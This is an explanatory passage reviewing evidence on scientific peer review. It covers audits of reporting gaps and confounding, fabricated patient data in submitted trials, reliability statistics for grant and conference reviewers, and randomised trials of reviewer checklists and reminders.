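Some reviewer requests made papers worse. Reviewers asked for additional analyses in 20 manuscripts, and in 15 of them the authors added unplanned analyses without disclosing that they were unplanned. Each extra comparison is another chance for a false positive. If a treatment does nothing and the authors test it in ten separate subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. Readers can allow for this if they know the analyses were unplanned. In three other manuscripts, the conclusion became more inflated after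 a reviewer asked for a revision.

An audit of the *BMJ* found a similar pattern with a different kind of omission. In *Do reviewers and editors detect inadequate descriptions of treatments?*, Schroter, Glasziou and Heneghan checked 51 randomised trials that the journal published in 2006. Of these, 57% described the treatment too vaguely for anyone else to repeat it. Reviewers and editors had not commented on most of the gaps, though authors fixed about two thirds of the gaps that were pointed out to them.

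Both audits covered only published papers, so they left out any flaws that reviewers caught in rejected ones. Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, also had reviews of rejected manuscripts, so they could partly check how much this matters. The reviews came from two trials of a reminder to reviewers, and the figures here are for manuscripts whose reviewers got no reminder. They looked at ten important items that authors often report badly. In manuscripts reporting trial results, at least one reviewer asked for clarification of 14.6% of these items on average, or about one and a half per manuscript.

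Nobody counted how many items needed clarification, so this is not a detection rate. But reviewers asked about only slightly more items in rejected manuscripts than in accepted ones. This suggests that leaving out rejected papers does not exclude a large number of cases where reviewers caught omissions. It may still exclude many cases where they caught flaws serious enough to get a paper rejected.

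The article by Ramirez and colleagues itself contains a discrepancy. For the reviewers without a reminder, it reports an overall figure of 13.1% with a 95% confidence interval of 18.6% to 23.6%, which does not include 13.1%. The other group has the same interval, so someone probably copied it by mistake. The error does not affect the conclusions, but it appears in both the abstract and the results, and the authors, reviewers and editors all seem to have missed it.

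### Do reviewers raise confounding?

In an observational study, researchers compare people who already differ in some way, such as drinkers and non-drinkers, instead of assigning them to groups. The groups usually differ in other ways too, such as income or smoking, and any of these may be a confound. Authors can adjust only for the differences they measured. There does not seem to be a published count of how often reviewers point out this problem when authors don't. The existing audits address the question indirectly.

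*Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) examined the abstracts of 60 observational studies that the *BMJ* published in 2018. Twelve were inconsistent about whether they were making a causal claim. For example, an abstract might set out to examine an association with a drug and conclude that the drug is safe. The auditors then checked the original submissions of those 12 papers and found the same problem in 11. In the twelfth, the authors had changed "impact" to "association" before publication, which made the wording more cautious but less clear, because they kept an analysis that only made sense if they were looking for a cause.

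The 11 out of 12 figure can't show how often reviewers miss such inconsistencies, because the auditors looked up the original version only if the published abstract was inconsistent. If reviewers had corrected 30 other abstracts, none of those would have been counted. Another audit, *Peer reviewers identified spin in manuscripts of nonrandomized studies assessing therapeutic interventions*, followed the manuscripts of 128 non-randomised studies of treatments through review. Reviewers identified some of the spin (presenting results as more favourable than they are), but had a limited effect on the conclusions in the abstracts, which are the part most people read.

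*Transparent and complete reporting of confounding in observational research* describes an audit of 120 articles from psychiatric journals. Of these, 55% mentioned confounding in the abstract or discussion, but only about 20% acknowledged that some might remain after adjustment. *Evaluation of confounding in epidemiologic studies assessing alcohol consumption* (Wallach, Serghiou and colleagues, 2020) examined 87 articles on alcohol and heart disease, a field where confounding is a long-standing worry. It found only one article in which the researchers thought confounding had probably affected their main findings, and five in which they urged caution because of it.

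All of these articles had presumably passed peer review, so either the reviewers didn't press the point or the authors and editors didn't act on it. Reviewers may also have raised confounding often and settled for another statistical adjustment. Someone would have to read the reviews to find out.

### False data that a manuscript does not reveal

A careful enough reader could have found any of the flaws described so far from the manuscript alone. Such a reader can still miss made-up data, because a manuscript usually contains only averages, percentages and test results, and these can look normal even when the data are invented.

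For *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), Carlisle, an editor at the journal, checked 526 randomised trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle had a spreadsheet of individual patient data for 153 of them, and found false data in 67 of those (44%). Among the 373 trials without spreadsheets, Carlisle found false data in 6 (2%). Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough to invalidate it, and classed 26% of the trials with spreadsheets as zombies, compared with 1% of those without.

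The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates the value of the spreadsheets. At first the journal asked for them only when a trial had already raised suspicion. From early 2019 it asked for them routinely, but mainly from the countries that submitted the most trials. So the trials with spreadsheets may well have contained more false data than the trials without them.

A fairer comparison uses all the submissions before and after the policy changed. In the first period, Carlisle had spreadsheets for 5% of trials and found false data in 4% of all trials. In the second, Carlisle had spreadsheets for 65% and found false data in 29%. If false data were equally common in both periods, Carlisle at first caught only about one in seven or eight of the trials that the later method would have caught. Carlisle was already an expert at detecting fabrication, so an ordinary reviewer with only the manuscript would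 presumably catch fewer.

One of the three zombie trials that Carlisle identified without a spreadsheet reported 32 percentages, each representing an even number of patients. If odd and even numbers were equally likely, the chance of that would be about one in four billion. Few fabricators leave such a clear trace in a manuscript. In another case, Carlisle edited a trial through five revisions, and the journal asked for the spreadsheet only after publishing it. In an analysis that took more than 24 hours, Carlisle sorted the spreadsheet's 536 rows by age, height and weight and found copied blocks of data.

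One person made these judgements, knowing where each trial came from, and says that prior suspicion influenced some of them. The 44% is not a rate of fraud, because "false data" also includes wrong calculations and honest mistakes. The journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what the editors considered minor errors.

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the same submissions. The journal had patient data for all 35 trials with problems serious enough for retraction. The researchers also scored the suspect trials with a standard risk-of-bias tool, which covers things such as randomisation and missing data. They rated 34% of the 35 worst trials as high risk, compared with 44% of those with lesser problems, which is not surprising because someone who invents patients can also describe excellent methods.

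Asking for data seems to help even before anyone examines them. In *Ask, and it shall be given you* (2025), Bramley reports that *Anaesthesia* requested patient data for 68 trials it had sent for review and received them for 59. After the request, researchers reported errors in their own manuscripts on six trials (9%), and one team withdrew its paper without sending any data.

### Flaws in plans

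A proposal has no results to check, so its reviewers depend on what the applicants write about their methods. There is little evidence on whether reviewers ask about missing methods, but it is similar to the evidence for manuscripts. Ramirez and colleagues also examined reviews of trial protocols submitted to *BMJ Open*. Without a reminder, reviewers asked for clarification of 11.3% of the ten key items for protocols, or about one item per protocol. The figure for trial results was slightly higher, at 14.6%, but it covered different items, so the gap doesn't show that reviewers are less careful with protocols.

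In Switzerland, researchers need a licence for an animal experiment. The authorities read a detailed description of the plan and weigh the harm to the animals against the expected benefit. In *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence*, Vogt, Reichlin and colleagues (2016) searched 1,277 licence applications for seven basic measures against bias, including randomising the animals and keeping the experimenters blind to which animals got which treatment.

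Applicants seldom described these measures, and the authorities approved the experiments anyway. Without knowing about the safeguards, the authorities couldn't judge the bias, and an experiment too biased to teach anyone anything has no benefit to weigh against its harm. They seem to have trusted the researchers to prevent bias, as the article's title suggests.

Some of that trust may have been justified. An applicant who always randomises animals might not think to mention it, so these omissions don't show how many of the experiments were biased. High approval rates are also not unique to badly described plans. Azilagbetor, Shaw and Elger (2024), in *Animal Research Regulation*, note that authorities approve most of the animal experiments that researchers submit. Still, the authorities could have asked about randomisation before any animals were used, and the applicant could have answered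 in a sentence.

Registered Reports, the two-round format described earlier, are the most systematic attempt to use review at this stage. Once reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the results, whatever they are. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it.

*Registered reports in forensic science* summarises early studies in which Registered Reports had a more realistic share of positive results than ordinary papers, and researchers rated their quality higher. But neither finding measures how often reviewers catch flaws in a study's plan. Researchers who choose this format may already be more careful than others. They also have less reason to hunt for a positive result, because the journal accepts the paper before anyone knows the results. The share of positive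 results could therefore fall even if reviewers never caught a flaw in the plan.

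## How far reviewers of the same proposal agree

Researchers have seldom counted the flaws that reviewers catch in proposals, but they have often measured how far reviewers agree, because most funders already collect several scores for each application. Agreement wouldn't prove that reviewers catch flaws, since they can all miss the same one. But if reviewers disagree so much that a proposal's fate depends on who reads it, the funder can't rely on any one reviewer to judge it.

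### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers score four proposals from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent), and each would fund any proposal they score at 5 or above.

| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Average | Who would fund it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 | Neither |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 | Reviewer 1 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5 | Reviewer 2 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 6 | Both |

The formula for the intraclass correlation (ICC) separates real differences between proposals from disagreement about the same proposal.

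ICC = variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance within proposals)

In the table, the two scores for each proposal are two points apart, which is a variance of 2. The averages (3, 4, 5 and 6) have a variance of 1.67, but some of that is due to chance. Even if the four proposals were equally good, averages of two scores that vary this much would have a variance of about 2 ÷ 2 = 1. That leaves 0.67 for the variance between proposals, so the ICC is 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 2) = 0.25.

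Kappa measures agreement on verdicts, such as whether to fund a proposal, and corrects for chance.

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two reviewers agree on 50% of the proposals (A and D). But each wants to fund half of the proposals, and two people tossing coins would also agree 50% of the time, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

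Four proposals are far too few for a reliable estimate, but an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.25 is close to what large studies of grant review find.

### How reliable grant scores are

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders. Following their 2025 protocol, the researchers collected 134,991 reviews, then excluded about a third, mostly because an application lacked two reviews of the same type. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) reports an ICC of 0.26 across 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, ranging from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities.

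Funders usually act on the average of several reviewers' scores, which is more reliable than any single score. Averaging over *k* reviewers divides the variance within proposals by *k* and leaves the variance between proposals unchanged. The reliability of the average is therefore *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the ICC for one reviewer. This is the Spearman-Brown formula.

Reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

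Foundation Dam, the Norwegian funder with the lowest single-reviewer ICC (0.18), had an average of 4.58 reviews per application. The formula gives a reliability of 0.50 for their average. Many researchers treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. To reach it, a funder needs 3 × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* reviewers, which for an ICC of 0.18 is 13.7, or 14 in practice. (The article by Hesselberg and colleagues gives 14 in a table and 15 in the discussion.)

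| Funder | Reviewers per proposal | ICC, one reviewer | ICC, average score | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 4.7 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 2.8 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 9 |
| EU Marie Curie scheme | 3 | about 0.40 | 0.67 | 5 |

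Reviewers for the Marie Curie scheme, which funds research training and fellowships, probably agreed more than those in Norway or Austria, but not by a wide margin. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) examined 24,897 proposals with three reviewers each and reported high agreement. Reviewers typically deviated from their proposal's average by only 5.4 points out of 100, and the ICC was 0.67. But final scores had a standard deviation of only 11 points, so 5.4 points could move a proposal a long way up or down the ranking. The ICC of 0.67 also probably describes the average of three reviewers, because any two reviewers' scores on the same criterion had a correlation of only about 0.3. If so, the formula gives a single-reviewer ICC of about 0.40.

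Journal reviewers agree with each other about as much. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel combined 48 studies of manuscript reviews and found a mean ICC of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17, according to *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014).

Low reliability also limits how well anyone else's scores can match a reviewer's. This limit is higher than the agreement between reviewers, which *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes as an upper bound on the agreement that an AI model could reach with them. If the ICC is 0.25, two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.25, but a model that could predict the average score of all possible reviewers would have a correlation of 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with a single reviewer's scores. A model could therefore agree with reviewers better than they agree with each other and still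 miss every flaw that they usually miss.

### Why similar proposals produce a low ICC

An ICC depends on the proposals as well as the reviewers. Suppose the funder in the first example had received only proposals C and D. Their averages, 5 and 6, have a variance of 0.5, less than the 1 expected from chance alone. The estimated variance between proposals would therefore be zero, and so would the ICC, even though the reviewers are still two points apart on each proposal.

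Something similar happened in Norway. Reviewers at Foundation Dam deviated from their proposal's average by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.00 at the Kavli Trust. Dam still had the lower ICC because its scores had about half the spread of Kavli's, with a standard deviation of 0.84 compared with 1.64. These figures put the variance between proposals at roughly 0.13 at Dam and 0.70 at Kavli. If Dam's proposals had varied as much as Kavli's and its reviewers had still agreed as closely, its ICC would have been about 0.55. Kavli had only twelve reviewers, so its figures may not be typical, but a narrower range would have the same effect anywhere.

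The most pessimistic results come from a research project on NIH grant review. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a close copy of the NIH process and found no agreement about the applications' quality. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analysed the scores that 412 scientists gave to 48 proposals in a larger experiment from the same project. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, and that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take 36 to reach 0.75.

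But NIH had eventually funded all of these proposals. It doesn't publish information about rejected applications, so the researchers had to start from successful ones. In the larger experiment, they widened the range of quality by using the original, unfunded versions of 24 proposals that were funded only after revision. Even so, they had few very weak proposals.

In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee took 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each with three reviewers, and calculated the ICC for the best two, the best three and so on. The single-reviewer ICC was 0.37 for all 72, but much lower for small groups of the best applications, and sometimes exactly zero. So a study could find no agreement about 25 good applications even if reviewers agreed fairly well about the whole pool.

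That counts against the claim that reviewers' scores are random, but it doesn't help funders much. As Erosheva and colleagues note, some funders now support fewer than 10% of applications, so they mostly need to choose among the good ones.

### Sending the same work to two panels

Agreement between individual reviewers' scores may understate how reliable a funder's decisions are, because many panels discuss proposals before deciding. A member who spots a serious flaw can tell the others. The best test is to send the same proposals to separate panels and compare the results, but few funders can afford to do this.

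The NIH project did this on a small scale by setting up four panels with overlapping sets of applications. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, reported the results as Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. Discussion raised it to 0.67 within panels, but alpha between panels was −0.05, no better than chance. Agreement within a panel therefore doesn't necessarily make its judgement reliable. The applications were again all good ones, so this may be a worst case.

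NeurIPS has run two much larger experiments on manuscripts. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees, each with its own reviewers and area chair. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their counts.

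| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Committees split | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Both rejected, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Split expected by chance | 39% | 35% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers. The conference grew more than fivefold between the experiments, but agreement hardly changed.

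The 2021 kappa may slightly overstate agreement. It counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as agreements, although neither committee made a decision on them. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27% and kappa is 0.31. But both committees had probably given most of the withdrawn papers negative reviews, so leaving them out may understate agreement.

The scores show a level of agreement similar to that in the grant data. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average initial scores was 0.575. If each average came from three reviewers, the Spearman-Brown formula implies a single-reviewer ICC of about 0.31.

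Reviewers agree more often about which work to reject than about which to accept, but this doesn't show that they judge bad work more consistently. When one committee rejected a paper in 2021, the other rejected it too 85% of the time, but a committee that accepted 23% of papers at random would have rejected 77% of them. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found a similar pattern in proposals. Using a hypothetical funding threshold, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the best ones. Yet their scores differed more on the poorer applications. Both results are possible because two reviewers who call a proposal "fair" and "deficient" disagree by a whole point but both want to turn it down.

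### Agreeing on a score without agreeing on the flaws

Almost all of this evidence is about scores and verdicts. *Peer Review of Grant Applications* points out that studies of agreement have usually not investigated why reviewers disagree. Two reviewers might both give the nap proposal a 4 but have no criticism in common, one objecting to the two rooms and the other to the vague exclusion rule. Or both might notice the rooms, but one might give the proposal a 2 because the study can't answer its question, while the other gives it a 5 because the team could easily fix the problem.

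The first situation seems common for manuscripts. Fiske and Fogg (1990) found that two independent reviews of the same paper typically had no critical point in common. For proposals, Pier and colleagues found no more agreement in the written critiques than in the scores. Forscher and colleagues counted how often reviewers used words such as "rigorous" or "inappropriate" and estimated that describing a proposal with a reliability of 0.5 would take at least 86 reviewers. This measure is crude, as they acknowledge, because reviewers can describe the same flaw in different words.

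Reviewers who know about the same flaws can still disagree about how much those flaws should count. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, gave 605 experienced reviewers short summaries of a proposal's strengths and weaknesses and asked them to score it from 1 (best) to 9. Everyone who read a given summary had the same information about the flaws, so none of the disagreement could come from one person noticing a flaw that another missed. When the summary described no weaknesses, 50% of reviewers gave the most common score for the proposal's scientific approach, but only 24% did when it described a risky approach.

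Pier and colleagues found the same thing with full applications. Their reviewers had identical instructions but didn't agree on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

Scores on separate criteria don't reveal much about flaws either. In the Marie Curie data, one reviewer's scores on different criteria correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7, while two reviewers' scores on the same criterion correlated at about 0.3. Pina and colleagues conclude that reviewers form a general impression and score each criterion to fit it. A low mark for scientific quality may therefore mean that the reviewer found a flaw in the design, or only that they disliked the proposal.

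In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a "fatal flaw". They rejected four papers for this reason, including one that a committee had wanted as a spotlight presentation. The committees disagreed about whether flaws in two other papers were fatal, and both papers eventually got in. So only six of the 203 split decisions are known to have involved a possible fatal flaw. Most of the others were presumably disagreements about how interesting or important a paper was, or about lesser flaws. These numbers don't include flaws that both committees missed.

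Reviewers could also flag papers that raised ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If every flag was justified, each set missed most of what the other found. If most flags were unjustified, the committees mainly disagreed about what counts as a concern. We can't tell which from the overlap alone, and the same is true of Fiske and Fogg's result. A criticism that only one reviewer makes could be a flaw that the other missed or a false alarm.

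### What several reviewers catch between them

Low overlap between reviewers' criticisms makes review less reliable. But if the criticisms are valid, pooling them will identify many more flaws than one reviewer would find.

Suppose three reviewers work independently and each catches 28.5% of errors, close to the *BMJ* detection rate. If all the errors are equally hard to find, each has a 71.5% chance of getting past one reviewer and a 0.715³ = 37% chance of getting past all three, so together the reviewers catch about 63%.

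Now suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer has a 55% chance of catching each one, while the other half are hard and the chance is 2%. The average is still 28.5%, so an experiment that measured only the average couldn't distinguish the two cases. But three reviewers would catch 91% of the easy errors and 6% of the hard ones, or about 48% overall.

| Reviewers | All errors equally hard | Half easy (55%), half hard (2%) |
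|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 3 | 63% | 48% |
| 10 | 97% | 59% |

In the second case, ten reviewers together catch nearly every easy error but still miss about four in five of the hard ones. The same arithmetic applies to AI models, where the hard errors are the ones that most models miss.

Real errors fall somewhere between these cases. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other planted error, so the errors were not equally hard to find. Differences between reviewers are less of a problem. If a journal picks three reviewers independently and at random from a large group, some panels will be better than others, but the overall chance that all three miss a given error depends only on the average chance that a reviewer misses it.

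The overlap between reviewers helps show whether all errors are equally hard to find or some are much easier than others. If all errors are equally hard, a second reviewer will report 28.5% of the errors that the first one caught. In the example with easy and hard errors, the second reviewer will report 53% of them, because nearly all the errors the first reviewer caught are easy. High overlap therefore suggests that more reviewers will mostly find the same errors, though a journal or funder that measured only agreement would take it as a good sign.

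Pooling reviews also increases false alarms. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of objecting to a particular sound part of a proposal, the chance that at least one of three independent reviewers will object to it is about 27%. Someone then has to decide which objections are right, and can't just rely on those that several reviewers raised, because they will tend to be about flaws that are easy to spot.

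### Noise or useful variety?

Some researchers think low agreement between reviewers is a serious failure of peer review, while others think much of the disagreement is healthy. In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, Lee argues that the first group overlooks that some disagreement is appropriate. For example, a statistician and a sleep researcher should notice different things in the nap proposal.

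Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would be perfectly consistent and usually wrong. Since any committee will make mistakes, it may be better for different committees to make different ones, so that no type of paper always loses. Reviewers may also agree for a bad reason. Forscher and colleagues found that, among the NIH criteria, reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because they can simply count a scientist's past grants and publications.

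The Norwegian data give this view some support. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. Specialists may know of more things that could go wrong, and each may know of different ones. Funders may also send specialists the most complicated proposals, which would produce the same result.

Part of the evidence that this disagreement is noise comes from having the same person score the same proposal twice. If reviewers disagreed because of lasting differences in expertise or standards, those who were harsher than average on a proposal should be harsher again the next time. Schmaling and Gallo asked 83 of their reviewers to score the same summaries again two weeks later, and much of the disagreement did not persist. The ICC between the first and second scores, averaged over six criteria, was between 0.31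 and 0.52 depending on the summary.

These were short summaries, and only 26 to 30 people rescored each version with weaknesses. The second round also used verbal ratings without numbers, which could have added some inconsistency. But changes of mind this large are hard to attribute to expertise.

Some of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between reviewers. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes the NIH team as saying that individual reviewers were internally consistent, but different people turned weaknesses into scores in different ways. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that adjusting for each reviewer's general strictness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%, so training that aims only to make reviewers equally strict would probably help little. Most of the disagreement depends on the particular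 pairing of reviewer and proposal, which could reflect both useful expertise and random error.

Scores can't show whether reviewers disagree because they catch different real flaws or because they raise false alarms. To find out, someone would have to check the objections behind the scores and count how many of those raised by only one reviewer were correct. If most were, combining the objections of reviewers who disagree would be an easy way to catch more flaws, but if most were false alarms, the critics of peer review would be right.

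Even if it is useful for reviewers to differ, a funder loses most of the benefit by averaging their scores. Suppose two reviewers miss a fatal confound in a proposal and give it 6 out of 7, while a third notices it and gives a 2. The average is 4.7, only slightly below Norwegian reviewers' average of 5.0, so the proposal looks ordinary despite its fatal flaw.

Discussion is supposed to prevent this, but it rarely changed scores much in the Marie Curie scheme. The three reviewers scored each proposal separately, then met to agree on a final score, which differed from their average by 10 points or more for only 1.5% of proposals. Pina and colleagues also looked at 1,424 proposals where two reviewers had agreed closely and the third had given a very different score. Even for these, the final scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the original averages. Some of the lone dissenters must have been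 wrong, and others may have been too generous. But a reviewer who alone has found a fatal flaw should be able to get a proposal rejected, and in most of these cases the third reviewer's score seems to have counted for only about a third of the final one.

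## Trials of checklists, added reviewers and training

Adding reviewers helps less than it could, because they tend to catch the same easy flaws. Journals and funders have therefore also tried to improve each review by giving reviewers a checklist, bringing in a reader with special expertise, or training people to review.

Most of the checklists come from reporting guidelines, so they cover whether a paper states something, not whether the design is valid. One CONSORT item, for example, requires authors to describe how they concealed upcoming treatment assignments. Authors could satisfy it by writing that the doctors read each assignment off a list on the office wall. The report would be complete, but the doctors could have steered sicker patients into either group. Likewise, the psychologists in the nap study could describe both rooms perfectly and still have a confound. To catch it, a reviewer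 needs a question about validity, such as whether anything besides the nap differed between the groups.

A reporting checklist can help with design flaws indirectly, by getting authors to describe methods that nobody could judge otherwise, but someone still has to judge them.

The trials also measured different things. Some counted the flaws reviewers found, some counted items missing from the final paper, and others had people rate the quality of the review or the manuscript. An aid can succeed on one measure and fail on another, for instance if reviewers spot a gap that the authors never fill.

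### A tool for finding omissions

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested an online tool called COBPeer with people who had never reviewed a randomised trial. The tool covers eight areas from CONSORT, such as blinding and harms, and lists the specific information a report should contain for each. If any of that information is missing, the area counts as incomplete. In a ninth check, the user compares the main outcome in the manuscript with the one in the trial's public registration, because authors sometimes switch to an outcome with better results.

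After some online training, 119 early-career researchers each used the tool on the first submitted version of one manuscript. Chauvin and colleagues asked them to take no more than 30 minutes. The team also checked the reports that the journals' own reviewers, 2.5 per manuscript on average, had written on the same manuscripts, and counted a gap as caught if any of those reviewers had raised it. Pairs of experienced researchers read every manuscript to establish which areas really were incomplete. They marked an area as incomplete only if the gap would be a real obstacle to using the trial in a systematic review, which combines all the trials on a question.

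In the eight CONSORT areas, the novices caught 86% of the reporting gaps, compared with 20% for the journals' reviewers. But they also raised false alarms about 39% of the adequately reported areas, compared with 23% for the reviewers.

| What the report should make clear | Novices with tool: gaps caught | Novices with tool: false alarms | Usual review: gaps caught | Usual review: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
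| Trial registration | 89% | 5% | 11% | 12% |
| How researchers generated the random sequence | 76% | 15% | 34% | 23% |
| How they concealed assignments | 82% | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Blinding | 57% | 24% | 20% | 16% |
| Definition of outcomes | 95% | 57% | 28% | 43% |
| Results for each outcome | 94% | 44% | 33% | 35% |
| Number of participants at each stage | 92% | 79% | 18% | 21% |
| Harms | 97% | 92% | 10% | 25% |
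| Switched primary outcome | 61% | 23% | 11% | 2% |

The usual reviewers' low detection rates match what the audits found, but their false alarms are more surprising. Across all nine checks, they raised a concern in 19% of the cases where something was wrong and in 20% of the cases where nothing was. Their comments therefore gave an editor almost no information about where the gaps were. Someone who raised no concerns would have classified an average of 5.46 of the nine areas correctly, more than the usual reviewers' 5.03 but less than the novices' 6.39.

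This may be a little unfair to the reviewers, who might have had good reasons to ask for details that a systematic review doesn't need. But Chauvin and colleagues had the experienced researchers recheck all 372 false alarms without knowing which group had raised each one, and the researchers changed their minds about only eight.

The novices did best where they could look for one specific thing, such as a registration number. On harms, they objected to almost every manuscript, so their 97% detection rate means very little. But overall, 59% of their objections were correct, compared with 38% of the usual reviewers'. Their specificity was lower because they objected much more often.

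This was not a randomised trial, and the two groups differed in many ways besides the tool. The novices also had some training and only one job, and they knew they were in a study. The journals' reviewers had to judge the whole paper, and nobody had prompted them to check these items. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the tool. Giving someone half an hour to check only these items might be enough without it.

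### Reminding reviewers what to check

A simpler way to use a reporting guideline is to email reviewers a short version of it. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials of this approach. Reviewers in the reminder groups received a list of ten important items that authors often report badly, with a brief explanation of each. The email asked them to check the items and request any missing information.

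One trial, CONSORT-PR, tested a reminder on reports of trial results at seven journals. The 122 papers published after a reminder adequately reported an average of 69.3% of the ten items, compared with 66.6% for the 121 published without one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points, so the reminder may have had no effect.

The other trial, SPIRIT-PR, is more relevant to proposals because it covered protocols, the detailed plans for clinical trials. SPIRIT is the reporting guideline for these plans. Speich and colleagues randomised 245 protocols submitted to *BMJ Open*, which published 178 of them. Two assessors read each published protocol without knowing whether its reviewers had received the reminder. They counted a guideline item as adequate only if every part of it was there.

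By this standard, the protocols contained 46.1% of the ten items with the reminder and 45.6% without it. The confidence interval was −5.2 to 6.3 points, so even the upper limit would mean less than two thirds of an extra item per protocol. The figures were also close, at 69.8% and 68.7%, when the assessors counted all 23 parts of the items separately, which would give credit if a reviewer had got the authors to add only part of an item. The protocols still had room for improvement, since more than half of the items were incomplete.

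Speich and colleagues suggest two reasons why reviewers might not have acted on the email: unpaid reviewers may not want more tasks, and they may know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. But Ramirez and colleagues' later analysis of the reviews suggests that the email had some effect. If the misplaced confidence interval in that article belongs to the reminded reviewers, they asked about roughly 21% of the items instead of 13%, or nearly one more item per manuscript.

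These extra requests didn't produce more complete papers, which is puzzling because authors in Hopewell's audit usually did what reviewers asked. The requests may have targeted the wrong items, as those of the usual reviewers did in the COBPeer study. Adding detail to an item that is already complete doesn't make the paper more complete. Comparing each request with the manuscript it was about could test this explanation.

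Doing part of the checking for reviewers doesn't seem to be enough either. In a 2022 trial described by Speich and colleagues, Jones and colleagues gave reviewers the main outcome from the public registration of the trial they were reviewing. This did not make the published papers more likely to match their registrations.

### Giving the checklist to authors

Journals can also ask authors to check their own manuscripts. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) randomised 1,689 manuscripts on animal experiments submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. In one group, the journal asked authors to fill in a checklist based on ARRIVE, the reporting guideline for animal research, and to give the page where they had dealt with each item. Nobody checked the answers against the manuscript.

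The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and none of them reported everything on the list. (The figure of 762 in the abstract has two digits swapped.) Only one of the 38 items clearly improved. The share of papers describing the animals' living conditions, such as food, light and temperature, rose from 52% to 74%. Authors can easily add these details at the last minute. Papers in the checklist group also stated more often whether the researchers had randomised the animals (42% against 29%), but Hair and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. Reporting of blinding stayed at about 19%.

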